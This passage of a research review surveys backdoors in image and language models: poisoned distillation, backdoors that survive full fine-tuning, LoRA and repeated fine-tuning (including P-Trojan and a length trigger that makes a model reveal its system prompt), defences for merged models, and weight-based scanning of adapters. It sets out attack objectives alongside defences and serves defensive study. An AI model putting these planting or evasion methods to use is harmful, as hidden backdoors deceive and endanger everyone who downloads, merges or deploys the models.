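$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{labels}} + w\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

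With ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images and gives them false labels, a clean teacher did protect the student. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from nearly 100% when the student learned only from the labels ($w = 0$) to almost zero when it learned only from the teacher ($w = 1$).

Ma's own attack avoids this protection because the clean teacher already misclassifies its altered images, so the labels and the teacher give the same wrong answer. Attack success stayed above about 80% for every value of $w$. In tests on ordinary images with only the trigger added, the trigger worked 99% to 100% of the time for the strongest versions of the attack, compared with 3% to 4% for students distilled on clean data.

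The main experiments altered every image of one class, which would take a lot of access. But the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time when only a tenth of that class, roughly 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, was altered. It was less reliable when the teacher's mistakes were less stable, and with one alteration method it succeeded only 6% to 13% of the time.

Ma tested only image classification, with a single pair of classes on each dataset, so the result may not carry over to language models. For image classifiers, it shows that a trustworthy teacher is not enough to keep a backdoor out of the student if strangers can contribute to the distillation data.

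## Does fine-tuning a few parameters leave an inherited backdoor in place?

A harmless adapter can end up in a backdoored model if someone compromised the base model first. LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods keep the base model's weights fixed, so a backdoor in those weights remains. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and might overwrite the backdoor, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

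Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, express the concern by splitting a compromised weight matrix into a clean part and a poisoned part:

$$W' = W_{\text{clean}} + W_{\text{poisoned}} + s\,BA$$

The user trains only $BA$, which the factor $s$ scales. The poisoned part never changes, so the backdoor stops working only if $BA$ cancels or outweighs the poisoned part's effect when the trigger appears. Deliberately cancelling that effect is hard for a user who doesn't know the trigger.

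The evidence supports the concern that an inherited backdoor can survive fine-tuning when the base model is frozen. Full fine-tuning usually weakens a conventional backdoor more than LoRA does, but it does not reliably remove it.

### Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether a backdoor could survive full fine-tuning, which was the usual method at the time. Their attacker publishes a compromised BERT model and wants it to put any text containing the trigger in a chosen class once a user has fine-tuned it as a classifier.

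Let $L_P$ be a loss that is low when the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ the loss that the user's training reduces. The user's first training step, with step size $\eta$, changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P^\top \nabla L_{FT}$$

Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions. The attack therefore penalises such conflicts while planting the backdoor. It also uses rare words as triggers, because the user's data seldom contains them and fine-tuning barely changes the vectors that represent them.

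After fine-tuning, the full attack succeeded on 100% of triggered film reviews, even when the attacker and the user had used different collections of reviews. It succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs in offensive language detection. It was much weaker on spam, succeeding on 58% when the attacker had the user's data, perhaps because spam contains so many other signs that it is spam.

Users could weaken the backdoor by training with a higher learning rate, which makes each parameter update larger. On film reviews, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 65% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

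### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA and prompt tuning

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuning methods. They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews. One method was prompt tuning, which learns a few vectors to place before the input and leaves all the model's own weights unchanged.

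The table gives attack success after fine-tuning. In the first three columns of results, the attacker planted the backdoor with a different collection of reviews from the user's. In the last column, both had the same data.

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | Full fine-tuning, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 45.8% |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.3% |
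| BERT, sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 44.7% |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 27.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 79.2% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| LLaMA, sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 92.3% |

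With different data, attack success averaged 43% after full fine-tuning, 90% after LoRA and 96% after prompt tuning. The lowest rates after full fine-tuning may mostly reflect ordinary mistakes, so full fine-tuning probably removed the backdoor in some cases.

Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoors much less when the attacker had the user's data. Average attack success rose to 66%, and success for the fixed-sentence backdoor in LLaMA rose from 14% to almost 100%. This scenario is realistic because many people fine-tune on the same public datasets. With LoRA, attack success stayed at 98% or more in all nine of these cases.

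An attacker can also prepare for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Hong and Wang (2023), in *PETA*, simulate the user's training while planting the backdoor. If $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights and $\delta$ for the small set that the user will train, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, \delta^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{user}}(\theta, \delta)$$

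The attack loss is low when the finished model handles ordinary inputs correctly and has a working backdoor. The attacker then discards $\delta$ and publishes only the base model.

Hong and Wang tested this on RoBERTa, using a writing style as the trigger and training only 0.5% of the parameters. After LoRA training, the backdoor succeeded on 87.2% of triggered inputs in an offensive-language task and 99.8% in a news task, compared with 81.6% and 99.6% without the simulated training. The simulated training helped more with adapter layers, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. There, it raised attack success on offensive language from 84.7% to 96.6%.

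The attack still worked when the attacker wrongly guessed the user's fine-tuning method or type of data. Backdoors prepared for LoRA succeeded 93% to 99.9% of the time when the user trained adapter layers instead, and the reverse gave similar results. When the attacker prepared for news and the user trained on tweets, or the other way round, the rates were 100% and 99%. But a conventional backdoor also reached 95% to 96% in that test. A frozen base model seems to preserve most backdoors without special effort by the attacker.

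### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Whether the backdoor survives depends partly on how many weights the user trains, and where. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of P-tuning, which learns vectors in place of a written prompt. The second version has more trainable parameters because it adds vectors throughout the network. In RoBERTa, attacks still succeeded 59% of the time on average after tuning with the second version, compared with 90% after tuning with the first.

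Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of the change matter more than its low rank. They analyse a single layer that gives each class a score. Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest factors by which the base matrix and the LoRA update can stretch an input. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the directions:

- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is how strongly the base matrix favours the attacker's class when the trigger is present.
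- $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is how strongly the update favours the correct class on the same input without the trigger.
- $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is how much the trigger can disturb the update's contribution.

If $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$, the correct class wins on the triggered input once

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

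Suppose the base matrix can stretch an input 20 times as much as the update can, and the three numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The user would have to scale the update by more than $\frac{0.3}{0.5 - 0.2} \times 20 = 20$. If the trigger didn't disturb the update, a factor above $\frac{0.3}{0.5} \times 20 = 12$ would be enough.

Luong and Chen's proposition needs a small correction. It assumes only a minimum for $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but the threshold has to use the actual value, because a stronger backdoor takes more scaling to overcome. Real models also have many layers, but the paper's measurements on BERT and RoBERTa still fit the explanation, since the LoRA updates were far weaker than the base weights.

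The updates may be weak because the compromised model is already good at the user's task. One backdoored BERT model scored 86% on customer reviews before any fine-tuning, which left LoRA with little to correct. This could also explain why full fine-tuning often fails to remove the backdoor when the attacker and the user share data.

Even a large weight change may not help if it is in the wrong direction. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that when an adapter with a suppressed backdoor was retrained, the speed at which the backdoor returned depended on what remained in the trigger's direction, not on the overall size of the weight change.

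The last factor is whether the user's data contains the trigger paired with normal answers, in which case training works directly against the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sentence-structure triggers did relatively poorly for this reason, since ordinary reviews may contain the same structure. That fits the LoRA results, but after full fine-tuning of RoBERTa and LLaMA on different data, these triggers worked better than the others. Unusual sentence structure may also confuse classifiers that have no backdoor.

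Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *MetaBackdoor*. Their trigger is the length of the input, so ordinary data can easily contain it. When they mixed 100 normal examples that met the length condition into the attacker's training data, attack success fell from 97% to 78% for a trigger that required one exact length. A trigger that required only a minimum length still succeeded 95% of the time. The model trained on these examples while it was learning the backdoor, so they may not have the same effect in later fine-tuning.

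### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Users may fine-tune a model more than once, and each round could overwrite a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can design a backdoor to survive this without knowing the later tasks. Their backdoor makes a language model refuse to answer when the trigger is present.

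The P-Trojan attack uses the same idea as the 2020 attack but adjusts the trigger as well as the weights. It searches for a trigger whose training gradient points in a similar direction to the ordinary task's gradient, so that training on the task also maintains the backdoor. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for the P-Trojan trigger and 0.20 for a conventional one. After fine-tuning on clean data for the same task, the attack success rate was 100% with the P-Trojan trigger and 70% with the conventional one.

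The next table covers two other models, each fine-tuned in two rounds. The first round used clean film reviews, the task the attacker had targeted. The second used mathematics and programming, with some film reviews mixed in.

| Model and backdoor | At release | After film reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger optimised only for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
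| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trigger optimised only for initial success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on clean data for the same task was enough to remove the conventional backdoors almost completely, but it had no effect on P-Trojan. The order of the two rounds made little difference.

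The film reviews in the second round helped the backdoor survive. When Cui and colleagues included them and updated all of Qwen's weights, attack success was 100% and accuracy on film reviews was 88%. Without the reviews, attack success fell to 67% and accuracy to 81%. Freezing part of the model kept attack success at 100% and film-review accuracy at 95%, but the programming score was only 10%, compared with 46% after a full update. Methods that help a model remember its earlier skills can therefore help it keep a backdoor linked to those skills.

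P-Trojan has some practical weaknesses. In the main Qwen test, the model scored 41% in mathematics after both rounds, against 59% for a model that never had a backdoor, although the scores were nearly equal when the order of the rounds was reversed. The triggers were 3 to 15 tokens long, so a reader might notice them. An existing detector caught 99% of the triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of the clean ones. Cui and colleagues tested only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, *TrojFM* (2024) reports attack scores of 0.63 to 0.85 out of 1 after defensive fine-tuning.

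A backdoor can also partly survive when the new task has nothing to do with the old one. Wen and colleagues used programming data to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt once the input reached a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news by topic, about 40% of the attacks still succeeded. The model classified 91.55% of the news correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

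### Defences that leave the base model frozen

The defence from Zhao and colleagues screens inputs instead of repairing the model. Their method exploits the fact that a backdoored classifier tends to be extremely confident when it sees the trigger:

1. Take the clean training data and replace its labels with random ones.
2. Use parameter-efficient fine-tuning to train a second copy of the suspect model on this data. The copy becomes unsure about ordinary inputs but keeps the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.
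3. Show each new input to this copy first, and reject the input if the copy's confidence is above a threshold.

In LLaMA models that users had adapted with LoRA, this reduced the success rate of the rare-word and fixed-sentence attacks from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. It was less effective against the sentence-structure trigger, where attack success fell from 71% to 29%. For the fixed-sentence trigger in BERT, it lowered accuracy by 6 points.

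Screening by confidence works less well against task-agnostic backdoors, which are not tied to one label. They distort the base model's internal representation of any triggered input, so any classifier a user later builds on the model will probably fail on that input. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the screening method on three such backdoors in RoBERTa models with LoRA. In eight of nine tests, attack success was still between 52% and 99.8%.

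Kim and colleagues also show why these backdoors survive when the base model is frozen. Full fine-tuning moved the model's representation of a triggered input well away from the attacker's distorted version, but parameter-efficient fine-tuning left it close.

Their own defence, Obliviate, adds two terms to the user's training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{p} \|W_p\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{h} \|a_h\|_2$$

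Neither of the added terms requires the user to know the trigger. The first rewards larger values in the small trainable matrices $W_p$, so that they have more influence relative to the frozen weights. The second discourages the model from concentrating its attention scores $a_h$ on a few tokens, because triggers tend to attract unusually high scores.

Kim and colleagues tested a defence across three kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, three backdoors and three tasks. It cut average attack success from 87.4% to 3.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The result is strong because they counted an attack as successful if any one of six triggers worked. When they changed the attack to counter both terms of the defence, it still succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time.

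Obliviate worked less well against single-task backdoors whose triggers were not inserted words. With LoRA, attack success was 34% for a sentence-structure trigger and 22% for a writing-style trigger. The term that enlarges the matrices also has no natural stopping point, and too much training on it can damage the model.

Cleaning the base model before freezing it was less effective. An existing cleaning method left attack success at 25% with LoRA and lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points. The user's later training could not recover that accuracy because the damaged weights stayed frozen.

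Luong and Chen propose a remedy similar to Obliviate, based on their scaling threshold. They randomly switch off parts of the base model during training so the LoRA update has to learn more of the task. They also discourage the update from following the base model's main directions and enlarge it after training. They report much lower attack success with little loss of accuracy.

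## Can a merged model be cleaned without knowing the trigger?

A developer who merges other people's models has the weights but usually not the data used to train them. The developer doesn't know whether any of the models has a backdoor, let alone which one, what the trigger is or which weights it depends on. But they know the base model, and they choose the merging method and coefficients. The simplest defence available to them is plain averaging, which often fails against backdoors designed for merging.

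Three newer defences change the weights in other ways. One resets suspicious weights to their values in the base model, one subtracts a backdoor that the developer trained on purpose, and one trains the merged model to resist triggers. In image classifiers, training for resistance has worked far better than the other two, cutting attack success from 98.4% to 0.5% in its main test. None of the three studies includes a language model.

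### Resetting suspicious weights

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* proposes Defense-Aware Merging, which looks for weight changes that serve the tasks but not the backdoor. It uses a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every weight and multiplies each task vector entry by entry:

$$\theta(m) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(m \odot \tau_i)$$

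Where the mask is 0, the merged model keeps the base model's weight. The developer needs unlabelled test images for every merged task, and repeats three steps:

1. Merge the masked task vectors, and adjust the coefficients so that the merged model becomes more confident about the images.
2. For each task $i$, search for one small pattern $\Delta_i$ to add to every image, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger.
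3. Adjust the mask so that the model is confident about the images $D_i$ both with and without the pattern.

If $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how unsure it is, the mask solves

$$\min_m \sum_i \big[\, H(\theta(m), D_i) + \beta\, H(\theta(m), D_i + \Delta_i) \,\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight given to safety. The paper describes separate masks for the tasks and the backdoor, but its implementation uses a single mask for both.

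The method assumes that weights involved in a backdoor react more strongly to the pattern than other weights do. However, the published algorithm chooses both the pattern and the mask to lower the entropy, which measures confidence, not correctness. A model that confidently assigned every image with the pattern to the attacker's class would also have a low loss, so the loss does not directly penalise a backdoor.

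Defense-Aware Merging reduced attack success modestly in a test that merged six CLIP image classifiers, including two backdoored ones that sort satellite and aerial images. Attack success on those two tasks averaged 70.8% with the most accurate existing merging method and 64.5% with Defense-Aware Merging. Accuracy over all six tasks fell from 85.9% to 85.2%.

The average combines very different results for the two backdoors. On the RESISC45 dataset, ordinary merging had already largely disabled the backdoor. Attack success was 46.0% without the defence and 43.4% with it, close to the 42.1% for a clean classifier. On EuroSAT, the defence lowered attack success only from 95.7% to 85.6%, still far above the 24.4% for a clean classifier.

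Extra clean models helped more than the mask. Adding one for each of the two affected tasks lowered average attack success over all six tasks from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for clean classifiers (24.8%). A developer who doesn't know which tasks are affected would need a trustworthy extra model for every task.

The study also reports that backdoors spread to tasks whose own models are clean. After merging with task arithmetic, for example, attack success on house-number images rose from 36% to 73%. But accuracy on the same images fell from 96% to 68%, so many of these successes may be ordinary mistakes. With RegMean, another merging method, accuracy stayed at 93% and attack success rose only to 43%.

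The researchers consider the defence successful against BadMerging too, because average attack success rose only from 35.8% to 36.4% when they added that attack. This is weak evidence, since they give no figure for the same attack without the defence. There is also reason to doubt the defence, because resetting weights to the base model's values cannot remove the base-model weakness that BadMerging exploits.

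### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues proposed Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction, which assumes that an unknown backdoor resembles one the developer can make. The developer takes any labelled image dataset and fine-tunes the base model on it twice, once normally and once with a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square. The developer then scales the resulting backdoor vector by a strength $s$ and subtracts it from the merged model:

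$$\theta_{\text{cleaned}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - s\,(\theta_{\text{square}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

They tested this on averages of ten CLIP classifiers for the same task, where one classifier contained a BadMerging backdoor. With a strength of 0.5, attack success fell from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet100. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on both datasets.

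The defence was less effective against Pawlak and colleagues' own sparse backdoor vectors. When the attacker combined four vectors, the defence reduced attack success from 92.0% to 64.9% on CIFAR100, but only from 99.9% to 99.1% on ImageNet100. The paper gives the same success rates after defence for five vectors, which looks like a copying error. Results also varied with the architecture. On CIFAR100, the defence cut the five-vector attack's success rate from 32.2% to 1.1% in a larger CLIP model, but only from 100% to 97.0% in a model built on ConvNeXt, another kind of image network. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline, which seems right.

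*From Parameters to Feature Space* retested subtraction on a merge of six different tasks. Against BadMerging, attack success fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. The retest used a strength of 2, four times the strength in the original tests, which may explain much of the lost accuracy. Against LoBAM, subtraction cut attack success from 86.1% to 8.6%, but accuracy again fell by about 20 points. In a larger CLIP model, subtraction raised BadMerging's success rate from 85.0% to 90.3%.

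### Do different backdoors share a direction?

Subtraction can work only if the known backdoor and the unknown one change the weights in similar directions. Pawlak and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.50 to 0.67 between BadMerging vectors and those of a conventional attack. Even if the developer could choose the ideal strength, subtracting a vector with cosine similarity $c$ to the unknown one would leave a fraction

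$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

of the unknown vector's length. For similarities of 0.50 to 0.67, that is roughly 75% to 87%. The backdoor may still fail, since attack success depends sharply on its strength, but subtraction would leave most of the attacker's change in place.

The similarities may also overstate what the backdoors have in common. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are the task vectors of two backdoored models and $w$ is that of a clean one. If all three have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine similarity $\rho$, then

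$$\cos(u - w,\; v - w) = \frac{1 - \rho}{2 - 2\rho} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Two backdoor vectors calculated from the same clean model can therefore have a similarity of 0.5 even if the backdoors are unrelated. The same is true of vectors calculated from one backdoored model and two clean ones, as in the published procedure for sparse vectors. If the similarity measurements also reused models, only similarity above 0.5 would be evidence of a shared direction. The similarities among BadMerging vectors (0.60 to 0.72) would still exceed that level, but those among conventional ones (0.39 to 0.47) would not.

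This fits the explanation that backdoors are similar because of weaknesses in the base model. Attackers who search the same base model for a weakness may all reinforce much the same one.

Experiments with backdoor vectors support a limited form of the premise. Adding a conventional backdoor vector strengthened a BadMerging attack, but adding a BadMerging vector did not strengthen a conventional attack. A shared direction alone would not obviously produce this asymmetry. One possible reason is that BadMerging's trigger already nearly works in the base model, so a small change to the weights is enough.

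The same weakness limits subtraction. When BadMerging's trigger works on a merge of entirely clean models, there is no malicious weight change to subtract. Pawlak and colleagues tested the defence only against triggers of this kind, although their sparse vectors let a conventional trigger succeed 100% of the time in a six-model merge.

### Training the merged model to resist triggers

*From Parameters to Feature Space* introduces Linear Feature Path Minimization, which trains an extra "anti-backdoor" model and merges it with the suspect one. It relies on an observation known as cross-task linearity. When two models come from the same base model, blending their weights gives roughly the same features as blending their features directly:

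$$g\big(x;\,(1-\alpha)\theta_m + \alpha\theta_a\big) \approx (1-\alpha)\,g(x;\theta_m) + \alpha\,g(x;\theta_a)$$

Here $g$ gives the features of an image $x$, $\theta_m$ is the suspect merged model, $\theta_a$ is the anti-backdoor model, and $\alpha$ is the anti-backdoor model's share of the blend. The developer can therefore estimate how the blend would behave without building it at every training step.

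The method needs 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a general collection, but no data from the merged tasks. It works as follows:

1. Find 16 directions in the merged model's 512-dimensional feature space that contribute little to classifying clean photographs.
2. Learn a "visual prompt", a few extra vectors that enter the model along with each photograph. The prompt should change the features strongly and consistently in those 16 directions while barely changing the rest. It stands in for the unknown trigger.
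3. Train the anti-backdoor model so that the blended features give the correct label despite the prompt. Before each update, alter the prompt slightly to make this as hard as possible.
4. Blend the anti-backdoor model's weights with the merged model's.

The main part of the training objective is

$$\min_{\theta_a}\ \max_{\|\Delta P\| \le r}\ L\Big(h\big((1-\alpha)\,g(x_P;\theta_m) + \alpha\,g(x_P;\theta_a)\big),\, y\Big)$$

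where $x_P$ is the photograph with the altered prompt $P + \Delta P$, $r$ limits the alteration, $h$ turns features into class scores, and $y$ is the correct label. Because the loss uses correct labels, a model cannot satisfy it by confidently choosing the attacker's class.

In the six-task merge attacked with BadMerging, attack success fell from 98.4% to 0.5% and accuracy from 63.6% to 58.7%. Most of the lost accuracy came from satellite images (62% to 46%) and traffic signs (43% to 33%), perhaps because ImageNet photographs resemble neither. Attack success also fell to about 1% when the researchers merged by averaging or TIES, and in a larger CLIP model. LoBAM's success rate fell from 86.1% to 3.8%.

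When two of the six models were malicious, attack success on the targeted tasks fell from 91.9% to 5.3%. On other tasks, the triggers changed 7% of predictions, down from 80%.

The theory explains these results only in part. The error in the linear approximation is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\kappa\,\|\theta_a - \theta_m\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the features curve between the two models. This bound is largest at an even blend. After training, the researchers found that linearity held only when the anti-backdoor model's share was roughly 0.6 or more, but they used a share of 0.5 against BadMerging. The success at that setting is therefore an experimental finding that the approximation does not fully justify.

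An even blend also halves the merged model's task vector, which dilutes the backdoor. Dilution is probably not the main reason the defence works, because attack success was still 39.9% without the steps that train along the path between the two models.

The researchers also tested an attack adapted to the defence. It makes the features of triggered images resemble those of the target class, and trains the backdoor to work along a path between clean and triggered features. This raised the attack's success rate after the defence only from 0.5% to 2.4%. The result is encouraging, but the defence's designers built the attack themselves and describe it as a general benchmark. An attacker who simulated the whole defence while training the malicious model might do better.

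### Comparing the three defences

The table lists the main results. Rows marked with an asterisk are not comparable with any other row because the models, tasks or attacks differ. The other rows all use the same six tasks, and those with the same attack are directly comparable.

| Defence | Attack | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Aware Merging* | Conventional, two malicious models | 70.8% → 64.5% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
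| Vector subtraction, CIFAR100* | BadMerging | 27.3% → 11.1% | 89.7% → 89.1% |
| Vector subtraction, ImageNet100* | BadMerging | 84.0% → 50.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Vector subtraction | BadMerging | 98.4% → 64.2% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | BadMerging | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |
| Vector subtraction | Adapted attack | 100% → 80.1% | 62.7% → 44.0% |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | Adapted attack | 100% → 2.4% | 62.7% → 57.1% |

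Two general methods for making models more robust also lowered BadMerging's attack success, to 10.0% and 4.4%, when they trained on the same visual prompts, but they reduced accuracy to 40.6% and 46.7%. Much of the protection against the backdoor therefore seems to come from having a good stand-in for the trigger, and the rest of Linear Feature Path Minimization mainly preserves accuracy.

It was also faster than subtraction, taking about 19 minutes compared with 3.7 hours, because subtraction requires training two models.

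All three methods clean the merged model without identifying who supplied the backdoor, so a developer could unknowingly use the same malicious model again. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a defence for merged image generators, notes that earlier defences for such generators also don't trace risk to individual sources.

### From image classifiers to language models

Subtraction would be the easiest of the three to try on a language model, since it needs only two fine-tuned copies of the base model. But its premise that backdoors exploit a shared weakness in the base model is probably weaker there, because the known language-model attacks on merging do not exploit one. A practice backdoor with one trigger and one response may have little in common with those attacks.

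Defense-Aware Merging adds a faint pattern to pixels, which has no direct equivalent for words. A developer could instead alter the model's internal representation of the text. The idea that a trigger shifts these representations fairly uniformly comes from a defence for language models, so this part of the method may carry over to text. Confidence is harder to measure for text, because an open question can have many good answers.

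Linear Feature Path Minimization faces a mathematical obstacle in language models because its supporting lemma relies on changes to the features that affect none of the outputs. Such changes exist when a classifier has fewer classes than features, but a language model scores tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand features, so there are generally none. The method may still work, since it also worked on ImageNet with 1,000 classes and only 512 features, where the condition can hold only approximately. The developer would also need prompts with good answers in place of labelled photographs.

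There is little direct evidence on merged language models. Most of it comes from Chen and colleagues, who tried general cleaning methods on their merge-conditional backdoor and got mixed results.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes another method for language models, which makes backdoors similar instead of assuming they already are. The defender implants several known backdoors that all produce the same response, and trains the model to represent their triggers similarly. The model then tends to represent the triggers of unknown backdoors in the same way, so they start to produce the defender's response too. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer normally when a trigger appears. The method works on internal representations, so it doesn't need backdoors to share a direction in weight space. This makes it a reasonable candidate for testing on merged language models.

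## Can adapters be checked before use?

An adapter should be easier to inspect than a whole model because it is small, the user knows which base model it modifies, and its entire effect comes from a few pairs of matrices. If backdoors leave a recognisable pattern in those matrices, a hub could scan every upload without running a model or knowing any trigger.

In laboratory tests, such scans have separated backdoored adapters from clean ones almost perfectly. But they have done much worse on attacks and base models their designers had not prepared them for.

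### Reading the weights

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and used it to train a classifier on adapter weights. For each adapter, they multiply the thin matrices together to get the full weight change, usually for two of the four matrices in every attention layer. In Llama-2-7B this produces a block of 64 × 4096 × 4096 numbers, more than a billion. A small neural network condenses the block and labels the adapter clean or backdoored. It learns the distinction from labelled examples.

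On Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 98.3% to 100% across 11 combinations of dataset and attack. In one of these settings, training on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97% accuracy.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They start from the singular values of a weight change, which measure how strongly it stretches an input in each of its main directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they compute five features:

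- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$;
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- the largest singular value's share of the total, $\pi_1 = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$;
- the entropy $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, which is low when a few directions dominate;
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

The reasoning is that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so the weight change that creates it should be concentrated in a few directions. Concentration raises the largest singular value's share of the total and lowers the entropy. Four equal singular values give a share of 25% and an entropy of 1.39, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 70% and 0.94.

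Each detector is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted one for each of three base models, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters each time. They then tested each detector on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters that were not used for fitting. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

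This test was easier than screening adapters on a hub, because the new backdoored adapters used the same two triggers as the ones in the calibration set. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags almost 6% of clean adapters has a 5% chance of flagging none of 50.

### Unfamiliar attacks and base models

When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on one type of attack and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 cases (guessing gives 50%). Training on three types and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. On AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, the classifier ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

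*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests whether a weight-based detector also works for other base models. The adapters label user prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor makes an adapter label an injection as harmless when the trigger is present. Lelle measured the size of the weight change in every matrix an adapter modifies, then took the mean and standard deviation of those sizes. The table gives the AUC of each statistic, which is the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

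| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | AUC, standard deviation | AUC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The statistic that worked perfectly on the small Qwen model was close to useless on the other two models. On Llama the mean worked instead, though the test included only three backdoored and three clean adapters. On the larger Qwen model, none of 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did.

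The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is a smaller problem, because the adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a hub could calibrate a threshold for each rank.

The two weight-space studies disagree about which features best reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was the least informative feature and that its concentration in a few directions was more useful. Lelle found the reverse. One possible reason is that Lelle's adapters also changed the feed-forward layers. Backdoored adapters changed those layers 1.9% to 2.9% more than clean adapters did, but changed the attention layers only 0.4% to 1.4% more.

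Lelle also ran a backdoored adapter while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean one. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for one attention matrix never brought the success rate below 47%. This comparison used a single pair of adapters, but it suggests a weakness in both detectors, which their designers tested only on attention matrices. The adapters that Liu and colleagues built can carry a backdoor entirely in the feed-forward layers and somebody else's clean skill in the attention layers, so a detector that examines only attention would miss the backdoor.

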